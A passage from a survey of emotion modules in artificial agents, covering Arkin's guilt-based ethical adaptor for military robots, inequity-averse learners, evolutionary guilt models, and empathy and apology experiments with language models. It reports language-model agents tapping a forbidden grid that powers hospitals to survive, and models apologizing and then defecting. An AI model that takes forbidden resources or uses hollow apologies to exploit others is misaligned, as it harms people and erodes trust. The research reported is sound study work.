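These experiments show that agents with emotion modules can adapt when their surroundings change. But the agents only changed how they pursued a high reward, such as by choosing a different arm, and the goal of earning that reward stayed fixed. No agent had to keep an assigned goal while something else offered a larger immediate reward, so the experiments don't test temptation. The closest case to manipulation was in the Tileworld, where a liar gave the emotional agent false information about tiles and holes but never tried to talk it out of filling the holes.

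Antos and Pfeffer's rules suggest two ways such a test could go wrong. A guard robot that does its job well may have the same uneventful night for weeks, and those steady results would trigger boredom, which scrambles its priorities. Someone could also distract the robot by staging false alarms, each of which would raise the priority of whatever goal seemed to be in danger. The value of guarding would stay the same in both cases, but because priorities range from 1 to 10, the goal could still lose up to nine-tenths of its weight.

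Antos and Pfeffer also defined sadness and anger, which bear even more directly on whether an agent keeps its goals and treats others well, but they did not simulate either emotion. Sadness follows a run of poor results and shifts priority from the agent's most important goals to its least important ones. This could free an agent from a hopeless task, or make it abandon a difficult one just before succeeding. Anger follows a setback for which another agent is to blame, and raises the priority of goals that undo the damage or harm the culprit.

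## Guilt as a restraint on a military robot: Arkin's ethical adaptor

Most designers of emotional robots and planning agents wanted them to perform well, and few studied how they would treat others. That was the main concern of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype that uses a computed form of guilt to change what a military robot is allowed to do. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab describes the work's aim as "an artificial conscience".

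### Before and after an attack

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain how the adaptor works alongside an ethical governor, a component without emotions. The governor checks each proposed use of lethal force against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. Its controller ordered an attack by default, but the cemetery counted as a protected cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why.

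The governor can only block harm that it foresees. The adaptor responds to harm that happens anyway:

1. Before an attack, the governor estimates the damage to civilians, friendly forces and civilian property.
2. Afterwards, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground.
3. If the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the guilt value rises. Criticism from operators can also raise it.
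4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. Once guilt passes a threshold, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission.
5. At the maximum, the robot loses all its weapons, though it can still do work such as reconnaissance.

Guilt never falls during a mission. The restrictions stay in place until people review the mission afterwards, unless an operator overrides them and takes explicit responsibility for doing so.

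### From a theory of guilt to four numbers

Arkin and colleagues adopted the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's description of guilt as a response to breaking moral rules, especially when this harms others. They chose guilt over shame because guilt is a negative judgment of a particular act rather than of the whole agent, and it gives the agent a chance to act better next time.

They took the mathematics from a model that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003, which predicts whether a person will feel guilty in a given situation:

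logit(P) = a × (β − θ)

P is the probability of feeling guilty, β is how strongly the situation provokes guilt, θ is the person's threshold, and a is a weight for the situation. The logit function converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The probability is 50 percent if the right-hand side is 0 and about 73 percent if it is 1.

The adaptor keeps mainly the shape of the formula from Smits and De Boeck's psychological theory of guilt. It drops the logit and uses a × (β − θ) as the amount of guilt. Their account of guilt includes judging oneself responsible, judging that one has broken a norm, thinking badly of oneself, worrying about the act and wanting to make restitution. In β, Arkin and colleagues replaced these with four measures of damage: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows,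 and property damage beyond the same limit.

### What the simulation showed

The main published example is a simulated rotorcraft on patrol with three classes of weapon and a maximum guilt of 100. It expected its first attack to harm no civilians, but the attack killed two and badly damaged a building. The mission was of medium importance, so a was 0.75:

| Component | Weight | Value entered | Guilt added |
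|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond the limit | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Property damage beyond the limit | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The guilt total passed the first threshold, so the robot lost its most destructive weapons. It made a second attack with less destructive weapons and again killed more noncombatants than expected. Guilt then reached the maximum, and the robot lost all its weapons.

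The deaths added only 1.5 points, and nearly all the guilt came from exceeding the limits. If the target had been important enough to allow both deaths, they would have added less than a tenth as much guilt as the damaged building. Disarming the robot would take 134 such permitted deaths, but only one friendly casualty. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, not recommendations for real missions. But the design itself lets military importance reduce guilt in two ways, because an important target raises the limits and an important mission lowers a. The same first attack would have produced 77 points of guilt on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

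The simulation showed that the program followed its rules, but it could not show that guilt reduces casualties, because the designers chose the scenario's data arbitrarily and did not compare the robot with one that lacked the adaptor. The first restriction also failed to prevent further deaths in the second attack.

Arkin and colleagues call the prototype a proof of concept and report no field test. A real robot would have to distinguish combatants from civilians reliably, which they considered beyond the state of the art in most situations. It would also have to recognize the harm it had done. They designed a review that could add prohibitions based on mistakes made during a mission, but had not built it. *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) reproduces a newspaper text that describes what Arkin's robots do "while fighting", which gives the impression that they were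 already in combat.

### Guilt compared with a harm counter

If a programmer renamed the guilt variable "excess harm," the robot would make exactly the same decisions. An experiment could test whether a plain rule works as well as emotion in the Soar agent or the emotional planners, but there is nothing to compare here because the guilt module is itself a plain rule. It works much like penalty points on a driving license, which add up with each offense until the driver has too many and loses the license.

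The psychology of guilt may still have helped the designers by directing their attention to unintended harm and criticism from others, and by suggesting a response that grows by degrees. But one of the adaptor's best features departs from human guilt. Arkin's robot cannot lower its accumulated guilt, whereas an agent in EMA can relieve its guilt by blaming someone else.

People often avoid an act because they expect to feel guilty about it, but the adaptor computes guilt only after an attack, and an increase has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. The governor assesses attacks in advance, but it uses rules and damage estimates rather than guilt.

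Guilty people also try to repair the harm and apologize. Arkin and colleagues describe a model by Amodio and others in which guilt first makes a person less willing to approach the offended party, then more willing once there is a chance to make amends. In their own robot, the only effect of guilt is the loss of weapons. Guilt does not lead the robot to call for medical help, and the robot has no way to apologize.

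The variable isn't tied to a specific act either, although guilt was chosen over shame for that reason. The adaptor adds all the harm together and responds the same way whatever the cause. If an outdated map led the robot to underestimate the danger to civilians, it would switch to a smaller weapon but keep using the same map.

### Arkin's defense and his critics

Arkin and colleagues use "guilt" to mean a variable that can change the robot's behavior, and they say the robot does not experience guilt. They argue that a robot able to lay down its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that cannot, and that uncertainty about outcomes should only make it less destructive. This is a good argument for the mechanism, and it applies equally to a harm counter.

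Arkin and his colleagues also suggested that a truly ethical agent may need emotions at some level, which is harder to reconcile with the adaptor. They had no model of compassion to build in, but argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war exhibits compassion, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. By the same reasoning, a robot that obeys a rule to disarm after excess harm would exhibit guilt without a guilt module.

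*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that such software activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity, and notes that Arkin admits this. This seriously limits the adaptor, but it is less of a problem for the architecture as a whole because the governor is meant to prevent harm.

Other objections concern moral machines in general. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that robots should recognize people's feelings but have no emotions themselves, because following an ethical principle is better than being subject to "the whims of emotion". The adaptor follows a fixed formula, so their argument counts more against the name "guilt" than against the mechanism. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor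 Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, hold that a robot's morality should grow out of its own bodily values and experience. By that standard the adaptor is too shallow, because a civilian's death affects none of the robot's own needs.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) examines whether being able to build an ethical robot also makes it possible to build an unethical one. Whoever sets the adaptor's weights could make them so small that the robot never disarms.

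### From guilt to empathy

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to robots that care for children or old people. He also warned that giving robots artificial emotions deliberately encourages people to become attached to machines, which can harm those people if left unchecked.

The first plan was for people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face so that caregivers wrongly think a patient is cold or apathetic. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen proposed a robot that would help caregivers understand what the patient feels. It would compute empathy by applying the guilt formula to different inputs, and express it through words, gestures and its distance from people. Empathy would therefore affect how the robot communicates rather than restrict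 what it could do, as guilt had. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) summarizes a later evaluation in the same setting, which used robots with an extended version of the rule-based governor.

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, gave moral emotions a larger role. Their robot would consult several ethical theories and, when these disagreed, choose between them based partly on its own emotions and those of the people involved. One test case was whether to give false encouragement to an older person frustrated with learning to sort pills. A lie might keep the person practicing, but mistakes with pills are dangerous.

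The next design left out the robot's emotions. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues surveyed 100 laypeople and 22 ethics experts about when the robot should deceive. The designers choose an ethical theory in advance, and the robot looks up the matching survey answers based on whether the person is performing acceptably and whether the person is calm or frustrated. It then picks truth or deception at random, weighted by those answers. With a 70 percent weight for honesty, it would lie in about three out of ten identical situations. Chen and colleagues plan to test the design on physical robots and list moral emotions as a future extension.

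In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) report from the surveys that laypeople were cautious about deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills badly, and that most of the ethical theories also supported caution. These findings can guide a designer, but the surveys didn't test whether computed guilt or empathy would improve a robot's choices.

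### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, define "mechanical guilt" as a running total of norm violations:

G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Each D is the weighted severity of the violations at one step, and γ is a discount factor. Arkin's adaptor had kept a running total 17 years earlier, though they present this one as an advance over his governor, which judges individual actions. The discount is odd in a record of past wrongs, because with γ at 0.9, a violation at step 20 counts for only 12 percent as much as the same violation at the start.

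Their system reduces the violations a proposed action would cause while changing the action as little as possible. A version that plans several steps ahead would also minimize expected future guilt, a form of the anticipation that the adaptor lacked. In a simulation with four agents crossing a shared space, near-collisions occurred in 18.7 percent of time steps without the system and 17.9 percent when it enforced only each agent's individual norms. The rate fell to 3.1 percent once the designers added a norm about the distance between agents. A designer could describe this norm as ordinary collision avoidance. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4 to 92.2 percent.

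Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave a guilt variable to agents run by language models. Four copies of a model must survive 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. Tapping the grid raises the guilt variable, called cortisol. When cortisol passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the agent's input describing strong guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable, for satisfaction, rises when the agent helps or joins others.

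When power was scarce, the two variables cut the rate of forbidden taps from 69 to 15 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60 to 13 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models are now well behind the best. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting similar moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start, and adding a memory of past guilt to the full system. The average numbers of forbidden taps per simulation were:

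| Resources | Model | Instructions only | Guilt and satisfaction | The same, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Low | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Without memory, the variables did much better than instructions in only one of the six cases, and worse in two. With memory, they did best in five. The last figure, 3.9 taps among four agents, varied little between runs, as it would if nearly every agent harmed people once and then stopped. The objection that guilt comes too late may therefore apply here too.

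Some agents apologized and gave power to others, which Arkin's robot could not do. Mohammadi and Yavari say nobody instructed the agents to do this, but the guilt message mentions an impulse to put things right.

The word "guilt" may affect what these agents do next, because a language model has learned from human writing how guilty people tend to act. Renaming Arkin's variable would not change his robot's behavior. Mohammadi and Yavari tested guilt and satisfaction separately and report that each had an effect. To find out whether guilt does more than a harm counter would, they would need to compare these agents with others that receive a neutral message at the same moments, such as "you have tapped the forbidden grid three times", and keep an equally neutral memory of it.

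## Guilt, envy and empathy in groups of agents

Robert Frank's argument for guilt concerned games in which a selfish player would cheat, and Arkin's robot never played such a game. Other researchers have put computed guilt, envy or empathy into groups of agents and measured how often the agents cooperated or helped. These experiments come closer than any other work on emotion architectures to testing whether an emotion module makes an agent treat others better. Most use a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

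### Envy and guilt as numbers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

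In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people also dislike unequal outcomes. Their formula for an agent's utility is

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own payoff, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over all the other players j. The weight α sets how much the agent loses when others are ahead of it, and β how much it loses when it is ahead of them. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) treats the two terms as simple models of envy and guilt. The models don't account for how an agent got ahead, so one that does so by luck incurs as much guilt as one that gets equally far ahead by cheating.

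With two players, an agent that exploits a cooperator is 5 points ahead, and an exploited agent is 5 points behind. The agent's utilities are therefore:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is the better reply if 3 is more than 5 − 5β, so β must exceed 0.4. With β at 0.5, for example, exploiting a cooperator is worth only 2.5. Guilt makes no difference against a defector, because an exploited agent is behind and has nothing to feel guilty about. Defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives at most 0, so mutual defection remains stable however large β is.

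A guilty agent's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other player to do. With β at 0.6 and no envy, cooperating is the better choice if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. If α is also 0.6, the threshold rises to 80 percent, because envy makes being exploited worse. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) finds a similar dependence among altruistic players who don't know how altruistic the other is. When the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to defect, the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs can support either general cooperation or general defection.

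### Learning to clean and to share

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave this utility to learning agents in two video games, each with five players on a grid. An agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field watered by a separate source, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water. Each round starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so an agent has to leave the field to clean, while the agents that stay collect the apples.

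In Harvest, an apple can regrow only if there are others nearby. If at least three are close by, a new one appears with 5 percent probability per step, but a patch stripped bare never recovers. Picking fast therefore benefits the picker now but harms the group later. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Because rewards in these games arrive at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older apples count for less. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. That guilt weight is much smaller than the 0.4 of the two-player game, but the guilt penalty applies at every step while the agent is ahead. If the totals kept 95 percent of their value at each step (an illustrative figure), the penalties for one extra apple would add up to 0.05 + 0.0475 + … = 1 for an agent that was ahead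 of everyone, equal to the reward for the apple.

Agents with the same learning algorithm but no envy or guilt failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined the others for picking too much. But the fines used up a large part of what the group had gained.

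The guilty agents that cleaned were behaving prosocially, and guilty agents also did so in a simpler test. Two agents were in separate rooms, and the one in the room with all the apples could press a button to send them to the other room. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones, although this could only reduce the number of apples they ate. Envious behavior is harder to interpret as concern for others. In another version of the test, the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's apples, and envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so.

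The agents learned to clean and to fine, but their concern for equality was programmed into the reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the signal works partly as reward shaping, giving the agent immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later. A plain bonus for cleaning might have the same effect. Hughes and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that shared a group reward, arguing that such a reward assumes away the question of how individuals come to cooperate. That is reasonable for a study of human cooperation, but an engineer deciding whether to add guilt would need the comparison.

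Hughes and colleagues call agents with guilt quite exploitable by selfish ones, because guilt produced cooperation only when nearly the whole group had it.

### When guilt spreads through a population

Researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study how a group of guilty agents could arise and whether it would last. In these models, each agent follows one of a fixed set of strategies written by the designers, and tends to copy agents that earn more. The agents don't learn how to help, and the simulation shows which strategies spread.

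Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Like Arkin's ethical adaptor, which they cite as a basis, their model counts an agent's wrongs until they reach a threshold. In the main version, one defection reaches it. The agent then loses γ, the guilt cost, from its payoff. This loss represents an apology or self-punishment and does not benefit the other player.

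Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other player 2, that a pair plays ten rounds, and that γ is 1.1. Three of the strategies matter most:

- A repentant agent defects in the first round, pays the guilt cost and cooperates from then on.
- An unrepentant agent pays the guilt cost every time but keeps defecting.
- A guilt-free agent always defects and never pays.

In the first version of the model, a repentant agent incurs guilt whatever the other player does. When it meets a guilt-free agent, it loses 1.1 and then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of −10.1. The guilt-free agent gets 18. Guilt-free agents take over the population at every value of γ.

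In the second version, an agent incurs guilt only if the other player cooperated or also showed guilt. A repentant agent now keeps defecting against a guilt-free one, and both get 0. Two repentant agents each pay 1.1 at the start and then earn 1 in each of nine rounds, which makes 7.9. Repentance can therefore spread. Pereira and colleagues show that it has the advantage over both kinds of defector if

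c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit to the other player and Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, γ has to lie between 1 and 9.

Both limits follow from the agents' payoffs. If guilt lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.5, an unrepentant agent can accept the loss and keep defecting. It earns 13 from ten rounds with a repentant agent, more than a repentant agent earns with another repentant agent. If guilt lowers the payoff by 10, two repentant agents finish with −1 each, less than if they had always defected. However, the formula compares only two strategies at a time. When all the strategies competed, repentance was the most common one only when guilt lowered the payoff by about 1 to 1.5, or by 1 to 5 if cooperating gave the other player 4 instead of 2.

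The competitors did not include tit for tat, a well-known emotionless strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the same example, two tit-for-tat players would earn 10 each, more than the 7.9 of a repentant pair, and a guilt-free defector would earn only 2 against one of them in ten rounds. The model shows that guilt can survive among defectors if it is conditional, but the protection comes from the condition, which an agent can apply without guilt.

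Checking whether someone else feels guilty may also take effort, so *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) added a cost for it. Agents with social guilt respond to the other player's guilt and incur this social cost, while agents with non-social guilt ignore the other player and avoid the cost. When every agent can meet every other, social guilt has the advantage over guilt-free defection in the example above only if the social cost is below about 0.72. Even then, a cycle can occur in which agents switch to non-social guilt to avoid the cost, guilt-free defectors exploit them, and social guilt has to spread again.

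Guilty agents did better when agents met only their neighbors. On a square grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbors, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 when the social cost was little or nothing. In networks of 1,000 agents where a few had many connections, even non-social guilt became common when the benefit of cooperation was high, because guilty agents formed clusters that shielded them from defectors. But clusters also protect cooperators without guilt, who dominated on the grid over a wide range of costs once the benefit was high enough.

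Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013), in *Emotional Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Social Dilemmas*, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas*, used emotions in the learning process to help selfish agents cooperate. In the later paper, the agents face a spatial dilemma and learn from local experience. A high rate of cooperation in such a setting is evidence of an effect of emotion only if agents without emotions cooperate less on the same network. Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, added a simulated mood to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. They report that self-interested agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt without punishment or other outside incentives. The Prisoner's Dilemma result is more impressive, because in the Stag Hunt a selfish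 agent already does best by cooperating with a cooperator.

### Apologies from language models

The 2017 evolutionary model treats an apology as an honest sign of guilt. Language models can apologize without giving anything up, so Han and colleagues at Teesside University examined what the models did next. In *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026), they told two copies of the same model, neither of which had an emotion module, how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. They made up this round so that they could test every possible outcome. Each copy then decided whether to apologize, saw the other's decision and chose whether to cooperate.

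The table covers cases in which a model had supposedly exploited a cooperator and then apologized:

| Model | Cooperated next | Its opponent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated in only 41 percent of the cases in which it had not apologized, so its apologies gave some information about whether it would cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time, so there were too few cases without an apology for comparison. Mistral often behaved like the unrepentant agent in the evolutionary model. It even apologized after being exploited, and in all 30 such trials without information about earlier rounds, both copies apologized and then defected.

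In a second experiment, an apologizing model could take on some of its opponent's penalty points. After one-sided defection, both models cooperated following such offers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not following those from Claude and Mistral. These patterns show that an agent that rewards every apology would be easy to exploit, but they don't show that apologies cause cooperation, because the models chose when to apologize and take on points.

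### Signaling a readiness to fight

The cognitive scientist Matthias Scheutz studied signals that might prevent conflict, unlike guilt and apology, which come after it. In artificial-life simulations, simple agents have to find resources to survive and reproduce, and two agents often compete for the same one. If each can sense how fearful or aggressive the other is, the one more likely to give way can do so before they fight.

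The game in *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution* (Scheutz and Schermerhorn, 2004) shows why an early signal helps. Each agent chooses to continue or stop, and every round in which both continue lowers both agents' payoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10, that the loser's small gain and loss cancel out, and that each round of continuing takes away 2. If the weaker agent stops at once, the winner gets 8 and the loser 0. If they first fight for five rounds, the winner ends up with −2 and the loser with −10. A signal that leads the weaker agent to stop at once therefore leaves each agent 10 better off.

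Scheutz, in *The Utility of Adaptation vs. Signaling Action Tendencies*, reports that strategies using such social information beat those that ignored it, and adaptive strategies beat fixed ones. In *An Artificial Life Approach to the Study of Basic Emotions* (2004), he tested a model of fear and anger across many parameter settings, which guards against results that depend on one favorable setting.

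These agents gained from avoiding fights, so the work is evidence that signals can reduce conflict but not that the agents made sacrifices for one another. "Action tendency" describes the signal more exactly than "aggression", because the useful information is how likely the agent is to continue. An agent that exaggerated this signal could make others give way, unless they learned to test its threats.

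### Making another agent's need one's own

Empathy can mean knowing what someone else feels or being affected by it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the two separately in agents with homeostatic variables. Their simplest experiment is based on a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a Partner that cannot get food itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low at each step.

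Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first was concerned only with its own energy, and the second could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, the Partner's need was added to the Possessor's own:

D = D<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 × D<sub>partner</sub>

The fourth version had both the observation and this coupling. As in other homeostatic agents, the reward is the fall in D. In this experiment, an agent's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and close to 0 when it is high. A coupled Possessor therefore gains about 1.5 by feeding a hungry Partner and about 3 by feeding itself when hungry, so it eats first if both are hungry. If its own energy is high, passing the food carries a 10 percent chance that its energy will drop. The expected loss is about 0.3, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by feeding a hungry Partner.

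Over 20 training runs per condition, only the two coupled versions learned to sustain both agents. Observation made no difference on its own, but it changed how a coupled Possessor helped. A coupled Possessor that could see the Partner's energy passed food more often when that energy was low, while one that couldn't see it passed food indiscriminately.

The pattern was the same when the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions, and in an open field where both agents could move but an accident occasionally immobilized one of them. In the field, a coupled agent learned to collect food and bring it to its immobilized partner.

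In a further experiment, the Possessor could not read the Partner's energy directly and had to infer it from an emotion display, a set of five numbers that depended on that energy. The Possessor learned to read the display by practicing on its own display. This worked because both agents produced displays in the same way. On the row of positions, Possessors with both coupling and observation kept the pair going for an average of 2,812 steps after this training and 1,182 without it. Possessors with observation but no coupling kept the pair going for 342 steps even with the training.

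As in Cleanup, the agents learned how to help, but the designers gave them the incentive to do so. Coupling the drives adds half of the Partner's reward to the Possessor's, so the Possessor is rewarded for the Partner's welfare. An agent that can see another's hunger but gains nothing by relieving it has no reason to act. The experiment confirms that recognizing distress is not enough to make an agent respond to it, but it doesn't show helpfulness arising from self-interest.

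Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a small planning agent whose calculations can all be inspected. In the simplest task, the agent switched from eating food to passing it to its partner when the weight on the partner's distress exceeded about 0.91. Helping left the agent with less energy, 0.54 instead of 0.79, while its partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, the agent fetched food and carried it across a corridor. Cutting the coupling, or feeding in the wrong partner's energy level, stopped the helping in both tasks.

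Sanyal argues that this is more than a relabeled social reward, because the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. But one of the four quantities in that score is the combined distress of both agents, so the partner's need counts directly. In Sanyal's most informative result, the corridor agent helped at every weight from 0.25 up when food and movement took little energy, but at none of the weights tested when they took a medium or high amount.

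Yi Zeng and colleagues in China have also used brain-inspired models to build agents with affective empathy, and have applied one to an altruistic rescue task. A later paper, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), combines altruism with imagining the consequences of one's actions and theory of mind, the ability to model what others think. A rescue task can test whether an agent notices need and gives up something to meet it, but not what the agent does when the other party only pretends to need help.

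### Empathy toward a selfish partner

Yoshida and Man did not test that either. The Partner in their first two settings was passive, and the two agents in the open field used the same network and learned from shared experience. No agent could fake its emotion display. The Prisoner's Dilemma at the start of this section suggests what a selfish partner would change.

If an agent adds w times the other player's payoff to its own, cooperating with a cooperator gives it 3 + 3w and defecting gives 5, so it cooperates only when w exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5w and defecting gives 1 + w, so it cooperates when w exceeds one quarter. An agent with Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 would therefore defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. With a weight above two thirds, it would cooperate with both. A guilty agent never cooperates with a player it expects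 to defect.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of agent in a repeated game with the same payoffs. Their empathy weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that counts only its own payoff, to 1, for one that counts only the other's. On this scale, the two-thirds threshold becomes 0.4. When the two agents had the same weight, both cooperated in half of the rounds at a λ of about 0.4 and in more than 80 percent at 0.5.

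The designers set each agent's empathy weight by hand, and the agents could not change it. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 met one with a weight of 0, the empathic agent cooperated and its partner defected, so the partner scored 5 points more per round. The agents could also learn to predict their partners, but this did not protect the empathic agent, because correctly predicting that it would be exploited did not change its weight. Prediction did not make selfish agents cooperate either.

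Albarracin and colleagues found that planning several rounds ahead greatly increased an agent's cooperation with a partner that played tit for tat. An agent that foresees retaliation has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on how much it cares. Planning ahead slightly reduced cooperation with partners that the agent expected to reciprocate only weakly.

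## Emotional displays that change how people treat an agent

The guilty and empathic agents played with other programs, but an agent playing with a person can also gain cooperation by looking pleased or sorry at the right moment, whether or not it computes any emotion. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch, one of EMA's designers, studied this at the University of Southern California. In each experiment, the virtual agents all followed the same strategy but showed different emotions. As in the FearNot! trial, the researchers measured how people behaved, not how well the agents treated anyone.

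### The same strategy with different faces

*Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments. In the first, 40 people played 25 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a virtual man named Ethan, who always defected in the first round and then played tit for tat. One version smiled when both players had cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the participant. The other smiled after exploiting the participant and looked regretful when both had cooperated. Both kept a neutral face otherwise.

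Participants cooperated in 44.6 percent of rounds with the first Ethan and 23.8 percent with the second. The displays accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between participants (r = 0.39). This is a sizable effect for a few facial expressions, though 40 people is a small sample. The experiment also had no Ethan with a permanently neutral face, so it could not show whether the friendly displays raised cooperation or the hostile ones lowered it.

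The hostile displays misled people about what Ethan would do, which could lose them points under the scoring in a later version of the game. Each player got 6 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. Over 20 rounds against the same strategy, a participant who always cooperated would get nothing in the first round and 6 points in each of the other 19, for a total of 114. One who took the smile as a warning and always defected would get 60.

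### Reverse appraisal

De Melo and colleagues explain these results by reverse appraisal. In ordinary appraisal, an event and a person's goals together produce an emotion. An observer who sees the event and the emotion can infer the person's goals. For example, someone who sees a stranger cheer when Argentina scores can tell that the stranger supports Argentina. Similarly, a player who smiles after mutual cooperation seems to want cooperation, while one who smiles after exploiting somebody seems to want to exploit.

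If people respond to this information and not to the face itself, a written statement of the appraisal should work equally well. In the second experiment, 926 people recruited online imagined playing one round with Ethan and watched his reaction on video. Joy became the sentence "I like this outcome", and regret became a statement that he disliked the outcome and blamed himself. Participants then rated how likely he was to cooperate next, from 1 to 7:

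| Outcome and emotion | No reaction | Face only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

Text and faces had similar effects, and using both added little. Joy after exploitation made no difference, perhaps because people already assumed Ethan was pleased with his gain.

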